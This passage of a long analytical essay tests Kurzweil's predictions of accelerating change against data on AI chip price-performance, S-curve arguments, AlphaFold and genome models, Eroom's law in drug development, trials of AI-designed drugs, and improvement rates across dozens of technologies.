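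How quickly computing as a whole became cheaper after 2015 depends on the share done on GPUs, and nobody has good figures for that. When Coyle and Hampton assumed that GPUs grew to 5% of computing by 2022, the combined cost halved every 16 years. When they assumed 50%, it halved every three years and eight months.

### AI chips since 2016

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, has compiled the most detailed recent series. For each quarter since 2023, it divides the total performance of the AI chips sold by the amount buyers spent on them, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar grew by 49% a year up to the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years (uncertainty range 1.4 to 2.3 years).

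Price-performance rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A trend estimated from only one half of the series would be misleading, showing either almost no progress or a return to the pace of the 1990s.

Most of the difference between this doubling time of 1.7 years and the 44 months that Coyle and Hampton found for GPUs probably comes from how performance is measured. Coyle and Hampton counted calculations on 32-bit numbers. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each, so its measure fully counts the gains from circuits that specialise in the shorter numbers AI uses. On this measure, Nvidia's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 from 2016, which is also an improvement of 49% a year over nine years. Two chips are a small sample, but they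 provide no evidence that progress has sped up.

Other estimates are lower. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that leading AI chips became 30% more cost-effective each year, which means doubling every 2.6 years. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* measured speed without regard to price and found growth of 36% a year. None of these rates matches the doubling every 11 to 14 months in Nordhaus's last two periods.

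Under Kurzweil's model, faster growth in spending should produce faster growth in price-performance. Quarterly spending on the chips in Epoch AI's series rose about 16-fold between early 2023 and late 2025, but price-performance growth held steady at 49%, which fits the model poorly. New chips take years to design, however, so the spending may not have affected price-performance yet.

Cheaper chips account for only a small part of the falling price of AI. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on AI tests has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 each year because of better hardware, better software and competition. A 49% annual gain in chips' computing power per dollar would by itself cut the cost by a factor of only about 1.5 each year.

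### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that $1,000 would buy 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his figure for the human brain, around 2023. He later lowered his estimate for the brain to 10¹⁶. *Halfway to the Singularity* compares that target with the data in the appendix to Kurzweil's 2024 book and finds a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. The data run from a German machine of 1939 to a Google AI chip of 2023.

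If so, Kurzweil's own data show growth slowing since he made the forecast. His formula gives 2.5 × 10⁹ calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000. Reaching 10¹⁴ in 2023 takes about 15 doublings, or one every 18 months, while the formula required 22, or one every 12 to 13 months.

Epoch AI's figures provide a separate check. They are in bit-operations, so dividing by 16 or 8 gives the approximate number of calculations on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers.

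| Chips | 16-bit calculations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁶ | Shortfall using 8-bit calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sold in early 2023 | 3.5 × 10¹³ | 290-fold | 140-fold |
| Average sold in late 2025 | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 110-fold | 57-fold |
| Google's TPU v6e, the best value in the series | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 44-fold | 22-fold |

So a factor of 100 is about right for 2023, and perhaps a little generous for the average chip. Using AI chips is fair to Kurzweil, because he said that his figures from 2000 onwards assumed the simpler calculations of neural networks, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Epoch AI's method favours him in some ways, since it uses theoretical peak speeds, leaves out the cost of the server around the chip, and prices Google's chips at what Google pays its suppliers. But if he meant 2005 dollars, adjusting for inflation shrinks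 each gap by about 40%.

At 49% a year, the average chip would reach 10¹⁶ between 2036 and 2038, 13 to 15 years later than forecast. The delay grows for more distant forecasts. In his 2005 book, Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by the mid-2040s. That is 40 doublings away, which would take until the 2090s at the present rate. Meeting the original date would require a doubling every six months. *Halfway to the Singularity* notes that the 2024 book gives no such numerical targets.

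The essay's own forecast for 2045, most likely 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, also looks doubtful. Growth of 49% a year would give about 2 × 10¹⁷, and even 30% a year would give slightly more than 10¹⁶.

### The S-curve objection

Modis thinks that computing is following an S-curve. His equation for the level at time t is

X(t) = M ÷ (1 + e^(−α(t − t₀)))

where M is the ceiling, t₀ is the midpoint and α sets the steepness. The matching exponential is M × e^(α(t − t₀)). Once the S-curve has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is higher by a proportion of p/(1 − p).

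| Share of ceiling reached | Exponential is higher by | Growth remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 100-fold |
| 13% | 15% | 7.7-fold |
| 33% | 50% | 3-fold |
| 50% | 100% | 2-fold |

Modis puts the knee at 13% of the ceiling because he judges that most people would notice a 15% gap between the curve and an exponential. A quantity that has just begun to fall visibly below its exponential will therefore still grow roughly sevenfold.

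The algebra is right, but a gap of 15% is too small to detect in data on chips. Tuomi found that the Pentium II fell about 70% short of his fitted trend, and that the Pentium 4 was back above it three years later. The rule also doesn't help locate the ceiling of a quantity that still fits an exponential, since the quantity could be at 1% of that ceiling or a millionth of it.

Also, a visible slowdown doesn't always mean the ceiling is near. The cost of computing was clearly falling more slowly by 2015 than in the 1990s. By Modis's rule, no more than about a sevenfold improvement should have remained, but the GB300 provides 37 times as much computing power per dollar as the P100.

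Kurzweil would say that a new S-curve had taken over from the old one. He expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and listed possible successors, including three-dimensional circuits, carbon nanotubes, and optical, DNA and quantum computing. The recent gains came instead from silicon chips with more parallel units, specialised circuits and numbers stored in fewer bits. He was right that price-performance would keep growing exponentially, but wrong about the rate and the technology behind it.

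Modis replies that a series of small S-curves forms part of a larger one, which also has a ceiling. He thinks the length of each stage indicates how close that ceiling is, because stages are longest around the middle of the large curve and get shorter towards its end. Shorter product cycles, which Kurzweil would see as acceleration, would then mean that growth is nearing its ceiling. But in Modis's symmetrical table, stages 30% as long as the longest occur at both 13% and 87% of the ceiling, so nobody can tell an early stage from a late one by its length without already knowing whether the longest stage has passed.

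### Modis's forecasts for chips and the internet

In 2012 Modis predicted that the number of transistors per processor would rise by less than a factor of eight before levelling off in the late 2020s. This ceiling came from Moore's expectation of three more generations of chips, each doubling the number of transistors, rather than from the equation. Modis then fitted a curve that he had constrained to flatten by the late 2020s.

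Chips have already gone well past that limit, although growth has slowed, as Modis expected. Nvidia's largest graphics chip of 2012 had about 7 billion transistors, and its H100, released in 2022, has 80 billion, an 11-fold increase. The Blackwell design of 2024 has 208 billion on two joined pieces of silicon, which is 29 times the 2012 figure in total, or 15 times for each piece. Moore's law, with a doubling every two years, would have given a 64-fold increase by 2024.

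Modis's forecast for the internet was further off. He wrote that use had already reached its ceiling in the United States, at 72% of the population, and would not rise much above 67% in the European Union. In the rest of the world, it would rise from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years, then stall for a long time. More than 90% of people in the United States and the European Union now use the internet. So do more than two-thirds of people worldwide, so the share outside those two regions is at least 60%, nearly double his ceiling. He had allowed for a second wave of growth in poorer countries, but only after a decade of stagnation that did not happen. He put the ceiling far too low even though the share of people online has to follow some kind of S-curve, because it can't exceed 100%.

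## Biology joined with computing, from genome models to new medicines

Sequencing and computing have both become far cheaper, but that doesn't show that either field speeds up the other. Kurzweil's argument depends on that link. Drug development is probably the best place to test it, because drug companies have adopted nearly every advance in both fields and new medicines are easy to count.

### The convergence thesis

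In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil described overlapping revolutions in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Genetics would let people treat biology as information and rewrite it. Nanotechnology would let them build things at the scale of atoms and molecules, going beyond what biology can do. By robotics he mainly meant AI at or above the human level, which he thought would matter most. He expected nanotechnology factories in the 2020s to make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials. Nobody had built one by late 2026, so nanotechnology at least is well behind his forecast.

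The idea gained official backing in 2002, when Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation edited *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*. They wanted to merge nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science (NBIC). They reasoned that all matter has the same building blocks at the nanoscale, so tools that work at that scale should serve every field. They thought that, with the right investment, many of their goals could be within reach in 20 years, including fast, direct links between brains and machines and more durable, easily repaired human bodies. By 2022 surgeons had implanted experimental brain interfaces in a few dozen people, most of them paralysed. US life expectancy that year was less than a year higher than in 2002, though the Covid pandemic had lowered it.

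Bainbridge and Roco (2006) predicted in *Progress in convergence* that converging technologies would be "the chief area for innovation in the coming years". This prediction covers where innovation would happen but not how fast.

Later official reports were more modest. The National Research Council's *Convergence* (2014) treats convergence as a way of organising research on problems that no single discipline can solve. One example is a treatment made from engineered gut bacteria, which would need DNA sequencing, software to analyse the data, materials science to put the microbe in a pill, clinical trials and a manufacturer. Most of the advice is for universities, and ranges from joint appointments to coffee and pizza for researchers from different departments. In 2018 the National Academies held a workshop on the structural and managerial problems that interdisciplinary teams face. These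 reports address a different question from Kurzweil's, but if anything they suggest that merging fields takes a lot of administrative effort.

### Shared tools and faster growth

People use "convergence" for several claims that need different evidence:

- Fields share tools. This is plainly true, since biologists use the same graphics processors as game players.
- Gains in one field speed up another. Supporting this takes a comparison of the second field before and after it adopted the new tool.
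- The combined pace rises. This requires acceleration in the strict sense, in results as well as in tools.

Even strong links between fields need not produce acceleration. Suppose biology's level, A, changes at the rate a × B, and computing's level, B, changes at the rate b × A. Both eventually settle into exponential growth at the rate √(a × b). If a is 20% a year and b is 5%, both fields end up growing at 10% a year indefinitely. For growth to be faster than exponential, each field's level has to raise the other's percentage growth rate. If both fields change in proportion to A × B, for example, growth is hyperbolic.

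Most of the help also seems to go from computing to biology. Computing has transformed biology, but biology has done little to make chips cheaper, although the first designers of neural networks borrowed loosely from nerve cells. If computing grows at a steady percentage rate and helps biology without being helped in return, as in the first pair of equations with b set to zero and B growing by itself, biology eventually grows at that same rate.

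### Protein structures before AlphaFold

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. The most common method of finding the shape is X-ray crystallography. Researchers purify the protein, get it to form a crystal, fire X-rays through the crystal and work out the positions of the atoms from how the rays scatter. Finding one structure could take months or years, and some proteins never formed usable crystals.

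Researchers have deposited their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since 1971.

| Year | Experimental structures in the archive | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 10,000 | |
| 2008 | 50,000 | About 4 years |
| 2014 | 100,000 | 6 years |
| 2023 | 200,000 | Almost 9 years |

The number of new structures per year rose throughout, but the percentage growth rate, which is the measure that matters for a singularity, fell. Experimental structural biology was slowing in that sense while computing and sequencing were improving quickly. Meanwhile, cheap sequencing had filled other databases with the sequences of hundreds of millions of proteins whose shapes nobody knew.

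### What AlphaFold does

AlphaFold is a program from Google DeepMind that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. The 2020 version, AlphaFold 2, works roughly as follows:

1. A search program collects similar sequences from other species.
2. AlphaFold lines them up and compares how each position has varied. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other.
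3. A neural network estimates how far apart the amino acids are, repeatedly revising its comparison of the sequences and its estimates of distance in the light of each other.
4. Another part of the network places each amino acid in three-dimensional space, and the result goes through the whole network again several times.
5. The program rates its confidence at every position from 0 to 100.

The main test of protein structure prediction is CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994. Its organisers obtain structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, and teams predict them from the protein sequences alone. Entrants don't choose the proteins and can't have seen the answers, so it is difficult to count only the successes.

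The usual score is the average of the percentages of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their true positions (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). If those percentages are 60, 85, 95 and 100, the score is 85. The organisers regard a score of about 90 as comparable with an experimental result.

On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score stayed around 40 from 2006 to 2016. The first AlphaFold raised it to nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 across all the proteins. Scores barely moved for a decade and then jumped twice, which is not the pattern of steady exponential growth. The score also can't exceed 100, so most of the possible improvement on this test has already happened.

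Google DeepMind released about 350,000 predicted protein structures in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later, roughly a thousand times the number in the experimental archive. That ratio overstates the gain in knowledge, because only about 35% of the predictions were highly accurate by AlphaFold's own confidence scores, though another 45% were good enough for many uses. The gain was still very large. Experiments had covered 17% of the amino acids in human proteins, and AlphaFold gave confident positions for 58%.

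### Does AlphaFold support the thesis?

AlphaFold is strong evidence that gains in some fields can transform another. It probably wouldn't have worked without fast chips, advances in neural networks, the sequence databases that cheap sequencing had made possible, and about 170,000 experimentally determined protein structures to learn from.

Protein folding was also unusually well suited to AI. Shaywitz (2026), a physician and long-time observer of the drug industry, argues in *AI in Drug R&D* that AI does well where there is plenty of relevant data, a clear objective, and fast, cheap and trustworthy feedback. For protein folding, there were decades of experimentally determined structures to learn from. The rules of folding are also much the same in all living things, so a sequence from yeast can help predict a human structure. Findings about brain diseases don't generalise across species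 in this way.

It is harder to tell how much AlphaFold has sped up the rest of biology. Google DeepMind cites an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures. That difference may partly reflect productive laboratories adopting new tools sooner. The archive of experimental structures passed 230,000 entries in 2025, having grown about 7% a year since 2023, close to the earlier rate. But the archive's growth is an imperfect measure, because researchers who trust a prediction may skip the experiment.

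AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, extended structure prediction to the way proteins bind to DNA and to drug-like molecules. Dubach (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds* that a newer system from Isomorphic Labs, Google DeepMind's drug-design sister company, roughly doubled AlphaFold 3's performance on difficult tests. But a drug needs more than a shape that binds tightly. Shaywitz points out that more than one million molecules are known to act on some biological target, while the drugs on the market number in the thousands.

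### AlphaGenome and Evo 2

Only about 2% of human DNA codes for proteins. Much of the rest controls when and where genes are active, and most of the common variants linked to disease lie in this noncoding DNA. Genome models are neural networks trained on DNA to predict what these noncoding stretches do.

Google DeepMind released AlphaGenome in June 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. The model takes up to a million bases of DNA and predicts the results of thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a certain tissue or where a cell cuts and joins the gene's RNA copy. To estimate a mutation's effects, a researcher runs the model on the sequence with and without the mutation and compares the predictions. In tests of how well it predicts such effects, AlphaGenome equalled or beat the best rival models on all but one or two of 26 tasks.

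A million bases is about one three-thousandth of the human genome. Google DeepMind acknowledged that AlphaGenome still performs poorly on control regions more than 100,000 bases from the gene they affect, and that it had not designed or tested the model for interpreting a person's whole genome. The model predicts what a mutation does to molecules inside a cell. Whether someone gets heart disease also depends on how those changes affect the body over decades, and on diet, age and luck.

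Evo 2, which the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, uses a different approach. Its developers trained it on about 9 trillion bases from all the main branches of life, with one task: to predict the next base. Nobody told it which mutations cause disease. Researchers score a mutation as

log P(mutated sequence) − log P(original sequence)

where P is the probability that the model gives a sequence. A strongly negative score means the mutation produces DNA unlike anything evolution has tended to keep, so it is probably harmful. With this approach Evo 2 classified variants of BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, with more than 90% accuracy. On ordinary one-letter changes within genes, some specialised models did better. The developers also left out viruses that infect animals and plants, as a safety measure, and the model performs poorly on them.

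Evo 2 can also write DNA. In September 2025 a team at Arc and Stanford University used it and its predecessor to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They tested about 300 designs, and 16 produced working viruses. A success rate of about 5% is very good when a test takes a few days in a dish, but it would be far too low in medicine, where a single test can involve hundreds of patients over several years.

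### Eroom's law

Better tools in other fields have not automatically produced better results in medicine. In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a financial analyst, and three colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved in the US per billion dollars of research and development (R&D), adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

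In *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, Scannell estimates that R&D productivity fell about a hundredfold from 1950 to 2010. This agrees with the figure of one halving every nine years, because a hundredfold fall over 60 years is about 6.6 halvings. Over the same decades, DNA sequencing, automated chemical screening and computer-aided design became orders of magnitude cheaper or spread throughout the industry.

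The law reflects higher spending rather than fewer new drugs. Approvals varied between 20 and 30 a year until about 2010. With approvals roughly constant, a hundredfold fall in drugs per dollar means that real spending rose about a hundredfold, or 8% a year for 60 years. Spending grew, as in Kurzweil's feedback loop, without increasing the number of drugs approved each year.

The measure is imperfect because it counts a breakthrough and a slight improvement on an existing drug as one approval each. The standard for approval rose in 1962, when US law began requiring proof that a drug works. A series that begins in 1950 also starts near a high point, since Scannell describes 1940 to 1970 as a golden age of drug discovery.

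The decline also appears in financial measures. In the early 1960s the industry's profits were about twice its R&D spending, but by the time Scannell wrote, R&D spending was larger than profits. Returns on investors' capital have also fallen since about 2000. Financial returns held up for decades after R&D productivity began to fall, because companies earned more from each drug.

In *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, a critic of Kurzweil projects that the cost of one new drug, $2.17 billion in 2010, will exceed the output of the world economy in 2329. The author calls the projection ludicrous and means it as a joke about the singularity. The date depends heavily on economic growth. If world output stayed at its 2010 level, a cost that doubled every nine years would overtake it around 2145.

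### Why drug research became less productive

The 2012 paper compared drug companies to a songwriter who has to compete with the Beatles' whole catalogue when it is available almost free. After a drug's patent expires, equally effective copies often end up selling for about a tenth of the branded price. A new drug for the same condition has to be better than a cheap one that already works well. Generic drugs made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% now. Companies therefore concentrate on conditions that earlier efforts failed to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease.

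The paper also blamed regulators who grew more cautious after each scandal, companies that added staff and projects with little regard for returns, and too much faith in brute-force screening. In his later essay, Scannell gives most weight to generics and to how well laboratory models predict which drugs will work in people, which he calls predictive validity. Animal models of bacterial infection predicted this well, so they quickly yielded antibiotics. Those drugs became cheap generics, which left little reason to use the models again. The diseases that still need better drugs are mostly those with poor models.

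A made-up example shows why speed can't compensate for a poor model. Suppose that 1 in 100 candidate drugs works, and that a laboratory test passes 80% of the drugs that work and 20% of those that don't. Out of 10,000 candidates, 80 good drugs and 1,980 bad ones go on to human trials, so 3.9% of the trials can succeed. If cheaper screening allows 100,000 candidates to be tested, there are ten times as many trials, which are the expensive part, and still only 3.9% can succeed. A better test that passes only 5% of the bad drugs raises the share to 13.9%.

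Cheaper sequencing and computing were not enough to offset whatever was making drug development harder. Defenders of convergence could argue that drugs would have become even more expensive without these improvements, which may well be true but is hard to test.

### The partial recovery since 2010

The downward trend ended around 2010, and yearly approvals have roughly doubled since. Scannell calls the improvement modest compared with the earlier fall. Even if R&D spending had stayed constant, a doubling would reverse only one of the 6.6 halvings. The typical new drug also now has fewer eligible patients, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases.

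The recovery is still some of the better evidence for convergence. Scannell thinks it came partly from modern genetics, which lets researchers match faulty mechanisms to the patients who have them and build laboratory models that predict well. This has helped most with rare diseases caused by a single gene and much less with common ones. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Minikel and colleagues found that drugs whose targets had support from human genetics were 2.6 times as likely to get from first trials to approval. Cheap sequencing has therefore helped medicine, mainly by showing which biological mechanisms are worth targeting.

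### What trials of AI-designed drugs have found

Drugs go through three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety and dose in a small group, Phase 2 tests for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients, and Phase 3 compares it with an alternative in as many as several thousand. No drug discovered or designed by AI had full US approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026) reports that venture capitalists have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, repeats an estimate that more than 173 AI-designed programmes were in clinical development in early 2026, but warns about the estimate's definitions.

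| Treatment | What AI did | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib (Insilico Medicine), for lung scarring | Helped choose the target and design the molecule | Lung capacity improved in a small Phase 2a trial |
| Zasocitinib (Takeda), for psoriasis | Machine learning alongside physics simulation | Beat an approved drug in Phase 3 in June 2026 |
| Intismeran (Moderna and Merck), for melanoma | Chooses targets in each patient's tumour | Met its goals in Phase 3 |
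| REC-994 (Recursion), for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain | Found a new use for a known compound | Safe, but with little evidence of benefit; later dropped |
| VRG50635 (Verge Genomics), for the nerve disease ALS | Identified the candidate | Failed to move beyond an early trial |

In the rentosertib trial, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20.3. The disease normally gets steadily worse, so a gain is striking, but the trial had only 71 patients in four groups, with 18 on the highest dose. Insilico has since registered a trial of 320 patients.

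Zasocitinib is the example closest to approval, with a decision due in early 2027, and also the most disputed. IntuitionLabs traces it to physics-based modelling that began around 2016 and aimed at a target researchers had already validated. AI drugs have a Phase 3 success if zasocitinib counts as one of them, but critics who exclude it can say there has been none of this kind. Because either side can get the result it wants by adjusting the definition, a fair count would set the definition before the results came in.

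Intismeran may be the best example of convergence in the table. Doctors sequence a patient's tumour and healthy tissue, an algorithm picks mutations that the immune system might recognise, and Moderna makes an mRNA treatment for that one patient, who also takes Merck's existing cancer drug Keytruda. Merck and Moderna announced that the combination met its Phase 3 goals for survival without the cancer returning or spreading. At 2007 prices, the sequencing alone would have cost millions of dollars per patient. Primack and Rychlewski point out that AI is choosing targets for individuals here, rather than developing drugs wholesale.

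AI-designed drugs have done better than others in Phase 1, but Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, warned that the advantage might not last in later trials. In a 2024 count by Jayatunga and colleagues, 21 of 24 succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. With only ten trials, the true Phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so it could be the same as the usual rate of around 30% or double it.

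The pattern would still make sense. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and behaves well in the body, which depends on chemistry that AI models can learn. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the molecule's biological target helps patients. Shaywitz quotes Daphne Koller, who founded the AI drug company insitro, as worrying that the industry is getting good at designing molecules for the wrong targets.

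### If discovery took no time at all

AI has cut early discovery from years to months in some projects, as Scientific Computing World reports. Suppose discovery takes 20% of a drug's ten-year path, and the other eight years go on trials and approval. If a share p of a process becomes s times as fast, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With p at 0.2 and s growing without limit, the factor is 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25.

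| Change | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 years | 8 years | 10 years | 1 |
| Discovery twice as fast | 1 year | 8 years | 9 years | 1.11 |
| Discovery instant | 0 | 8 years | 8 years | 1.25 |
| Trials and approval twice as fast | 2 years | 4 years | 6 years | 1.67 |
| Discovery instant, trials and approval twice as fast | 0 | 4 years | 4 years | 2.5 |

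So halving the time spent on trials and approval would help more than eliminating the time spent on discovery. Rentosertib's history roughly fits this. Insilico chose the compound in early 2021, after about 18 months' work, and was still testing it more than five years later.

If the path is 1.25 times faster, each drug arrives two years earlier. After that one-off gain, approvals continue at the old yearly rate, not one 25% higher, unless companies run more trials or more of the trials succeed. Pearlman (2026), in *The Power of the Gatekeeper*, compares the situation to seven lanes of traffic feeding into a single slow toll booth, where a Ferrari gets through no sooner than an old Toyota.

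A higher Phase 1 success rate has a similar limit. The industry group BIO found that from 2011 to 2020, 29% of drugs in Phase 2 passed, 58% of those in Phase 3 passed, and 91% of those that reached review won approval. Together, these rates give a drug entering Phase 2 about a 15% chance of approval. If AI gets more drugs through Phase 1 and changes nothing else, companies will pay for more Phase 2 trials, but each drug will still have the same 15% chance. Doubling the Phase 2 success rate would double the number of approvals from the same number of Phase 2 trials, though companies would also have to pay for more Phase 3 trials.

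### Could AI shorten the trials?

The bottleneck argument assumes that trials stay as they are. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in a 2024 essay that many trials are slow because the drugs barely work. The statistics partly support him. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit at the usual standard of evidence, a trial needs about

16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

patients in each group, where δ is the average benefit and σ is the natural spread between patients. If the benefit is a quarter of the spread, each group needs 256 patients. If it is half the spread, 64 are enough. Doubling a drug's effect therefore cuts the size of the trial by three-quarters.

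The Covid vaccines of 2020 show how fast trials can go. The main Pfizer–BioNTech trial enrolled about 43,000 people, and US regulators authorised the vaccine less than five months after the trial began. The vaccine worked very well, governments paid for manufacturing in advance, and the virus was spreading so widely that the 170 infections needed for the main analysis occurred within months. AI contributed little to that speed. Trials for slow diseases can't go as fast because they must run long enough for patients to get worse, and as Shaywitz points out, no amount of computing makes a neurodegenerative disease progress faster.

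For slow diseases, researchers would need an early sign that reliably predicts the later outcome. Koller expects better measurements of human biology to provide such signs, which would let trials enrol the patients most likely to respond and detect failures sooner. Shaywitz agrees in principle but is cautious after working on such signs at Merck. To prove that a sign predicts the outcome, researchers must observe both in many patients, and regulators demand a lot of evidence before they accept the sign in place of the outcome. Companies also have little incentive to pay for that work, because their rivals can use a sign once it is proven. Scannell sees the same incentive problem with better disease models.

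AI has already reduced the work within clinical trials. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency accepted a method that uses a model trained on past patients to predict how each new patient would fare on placebo. If the predictions have a correlation of r with the actual outcomes, the trial needs 1 − r² times the usual number of patients, so a correlation of 0.5 means a quarter fewer patients. In 2025 the agency also approved an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials. Both methods are useful, but they still depend on giving the drug to patients and waiting to see its effects.

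Investors disagree about how much AI will change drug development. Bijan Salehizadeh of NaviMed Capital told Primack and Rychlewski that he expects AI to handle statistics and paperwork, but not the hard work of setting up trials at hundreds of sites. Robert Nelsen of Arch Venture Partners expects AI to "fundamentally disrupt the industry", but only with more data on cells and populations, regulatory reform and eventually quantum computing. Fortune (2025) notes that drug development is slow partly by design, to protect patients.

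The leaders of AI companies are much more optimistic. Pearlman (2026), in *Why are so many AI kingpins moving toward drug discovery?*, quotes two of them. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in April 2025 that the end of disease might be within reach in "the next decade or so", and Amodei wrote in August 2026 that curing most human disease would be possible in about five to ten years. Pearlman takes the 16 months between the statements as a sign that the date keeps receding, which is unfair because two different people were making different predictions. Amodei's forecast means roughly 2031 to 2036. A drug that enters an eight-year course of trials and approval at the end of 2026 will reach patients at the end of 2034. For the early part of his range, the cures would have to be in trials already, or the trials would have to become much shorter.

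## Rates of improvement across many technologies

Drug development is a slow field and DNA sequencing a fast one, and neither shows how quickly the average technology improves. Estimating that average requires a large set of technologies chosen without regard to how quickly they improved. Two research groups, one that started at the Santa Fe Institute and another at MIT, have assembled sets that come fairly close to this. Most of the technologies they studied improve by a roughly steady percentage each year, but far more slowly than computing or sequencing.

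### Cost records for 66 technologies

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected inflation-adjusted costs and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronic hardware, energy sources and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They concluded that "information technologies are not special" in the shape of their curves, since other products, such as beer, also get cheaper exponentially, though beer does so much more slowly.

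*How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) used nearly the same database, so its results aren't independent, but it gives a yearly rate for each of 66 technologies. The median technology's cost fell by about 6% a year, halving roughly every 12 years. Nuclear electricity became more expensive, while the cost of DNA sequencing fell at a continuous rate of 84% a year, halving every ten months.

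Only five of the 66 costs fell faster than 12% a year, all of them in genomics or electronic hardware. The costs of DNA sequencing, hard disks, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes fell at rates of 36% to 84% a year. The next fastest decline was in the cost of polyester fibre, at 12%.

The MIT researchers measured performance as well as cost. In *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance*, Magee, Basnet and colleagues (2014) studied 28 technological domains and found that an exponential curve fitted the data well in all of them. A related paper, *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, reports measured rates of 3% to 65% a year.

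### Estimates from patents

Most technologies have no long record of cost or performance, so *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) uses patents to estimate how fast they improve. It divides almost the whole US patent system into 1,757 domains and calculates how central each domain's patents are in the network of citations between patents. It then converts centrality into a yearly rate of improvement, based on earlier work on about 30 domains with measured performance, which found that domains with more central patents improve faster.

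The average estimated rate of improvement is 19% a year, but a few very fast domains raise it, and the median is nearer 12%. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, the estimates range from 2% for hair removal and wrinkle treatment to 216% for a kind of software that exchanges information across several channels. More than 80% of domains improve by less than 25% a year.

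This is the best sample available, because it includes domains whether or not they improved much. But the rates are predictions, and the fastest ones, such as 216% a year, are far outside the range that anyone has measured. The method seems more dependable in the middle of its range. It predicts that computer chips improve by 36.5% a year, and a doubling every two years would be about 41% a year.

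### Which technologies leave a record

Researchers chose the technologies in the cost databases mainly because data were available. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten consecutive years of data on both cost and production, so a product that failed after three years could not qualify. People also rarely compile decades of prices for a technology that few people buy. This selection probably makes the typical technology seem to improve faster than it does.

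Farmer and Lafond also dropped 13 of their 66 technologies from their forecasting tests because the evidence of improvement was too weak. These include crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. Leaving them out raises the median rate of improvement only from 6% to 7%. The technologies that never entered the database are a bigger concern, because nobody knows how many there are.

Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the remaining 53. The chemical records come from a book published in 1972, so they end before the first oil shock, in 1973, raised the price of the raw material for many plastics. But the median for the other 14 technologies is about the same, so the chemicals don't seem to distort the overall result.

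Another bias has the opposite effect and understates some rates, because cost per unit misses improvements in quality. The database counts older and newer televisions as the same product, for example, even though the newer ones are much better. Correcting for this would raise some of the slower rates, though probably not to anything like those of chips.

### Twenty years at 3%, 10% and 40%

Differences in yearly rates compound into very different outcomes over two decades.

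| Yearly improvement | Gain over 20 years | Technologies at about this rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | Cruising speed of passenger jets since about 1960; the cost of coal over 150 years |
| 3% | 1.8-fold | Japanese beer; sodium chlorate, an industrial chemical |
| 10% | 6.7-fold | Solar panels since 1980; polypropylene |
| 40% | 837-fold | Transistors per chip under the two-year version of Moore's law; laser diodes |

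A technology that improves by 40% a year for 20 years gains as much as one that improves by 10% a year for 71 years or 3% a year for 228 years.

The cost of solar panels has fallen quickly for an energy technology, but more slowly than the cost of computing. A watt of solar capacity cost about $1,910 in 1956 (in 2013 dollars) and 82 cents in 2013. This 2,330-fold fall took 57 years, while a technology improving by 40% a year would take 23.

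Aircraft show how a technology's rate of improvement can change. The Douglas DC-3 of the mid-1930s cruised at a little over 300 kilometres an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 900, an improvement of roughly 5% a year. Ordinary passenger jets still cruise at about 900. Concorde flew more than twice as fast, but airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement. Speed alone understates aviation's progress, because fuel use per passenger and safety kept improving.

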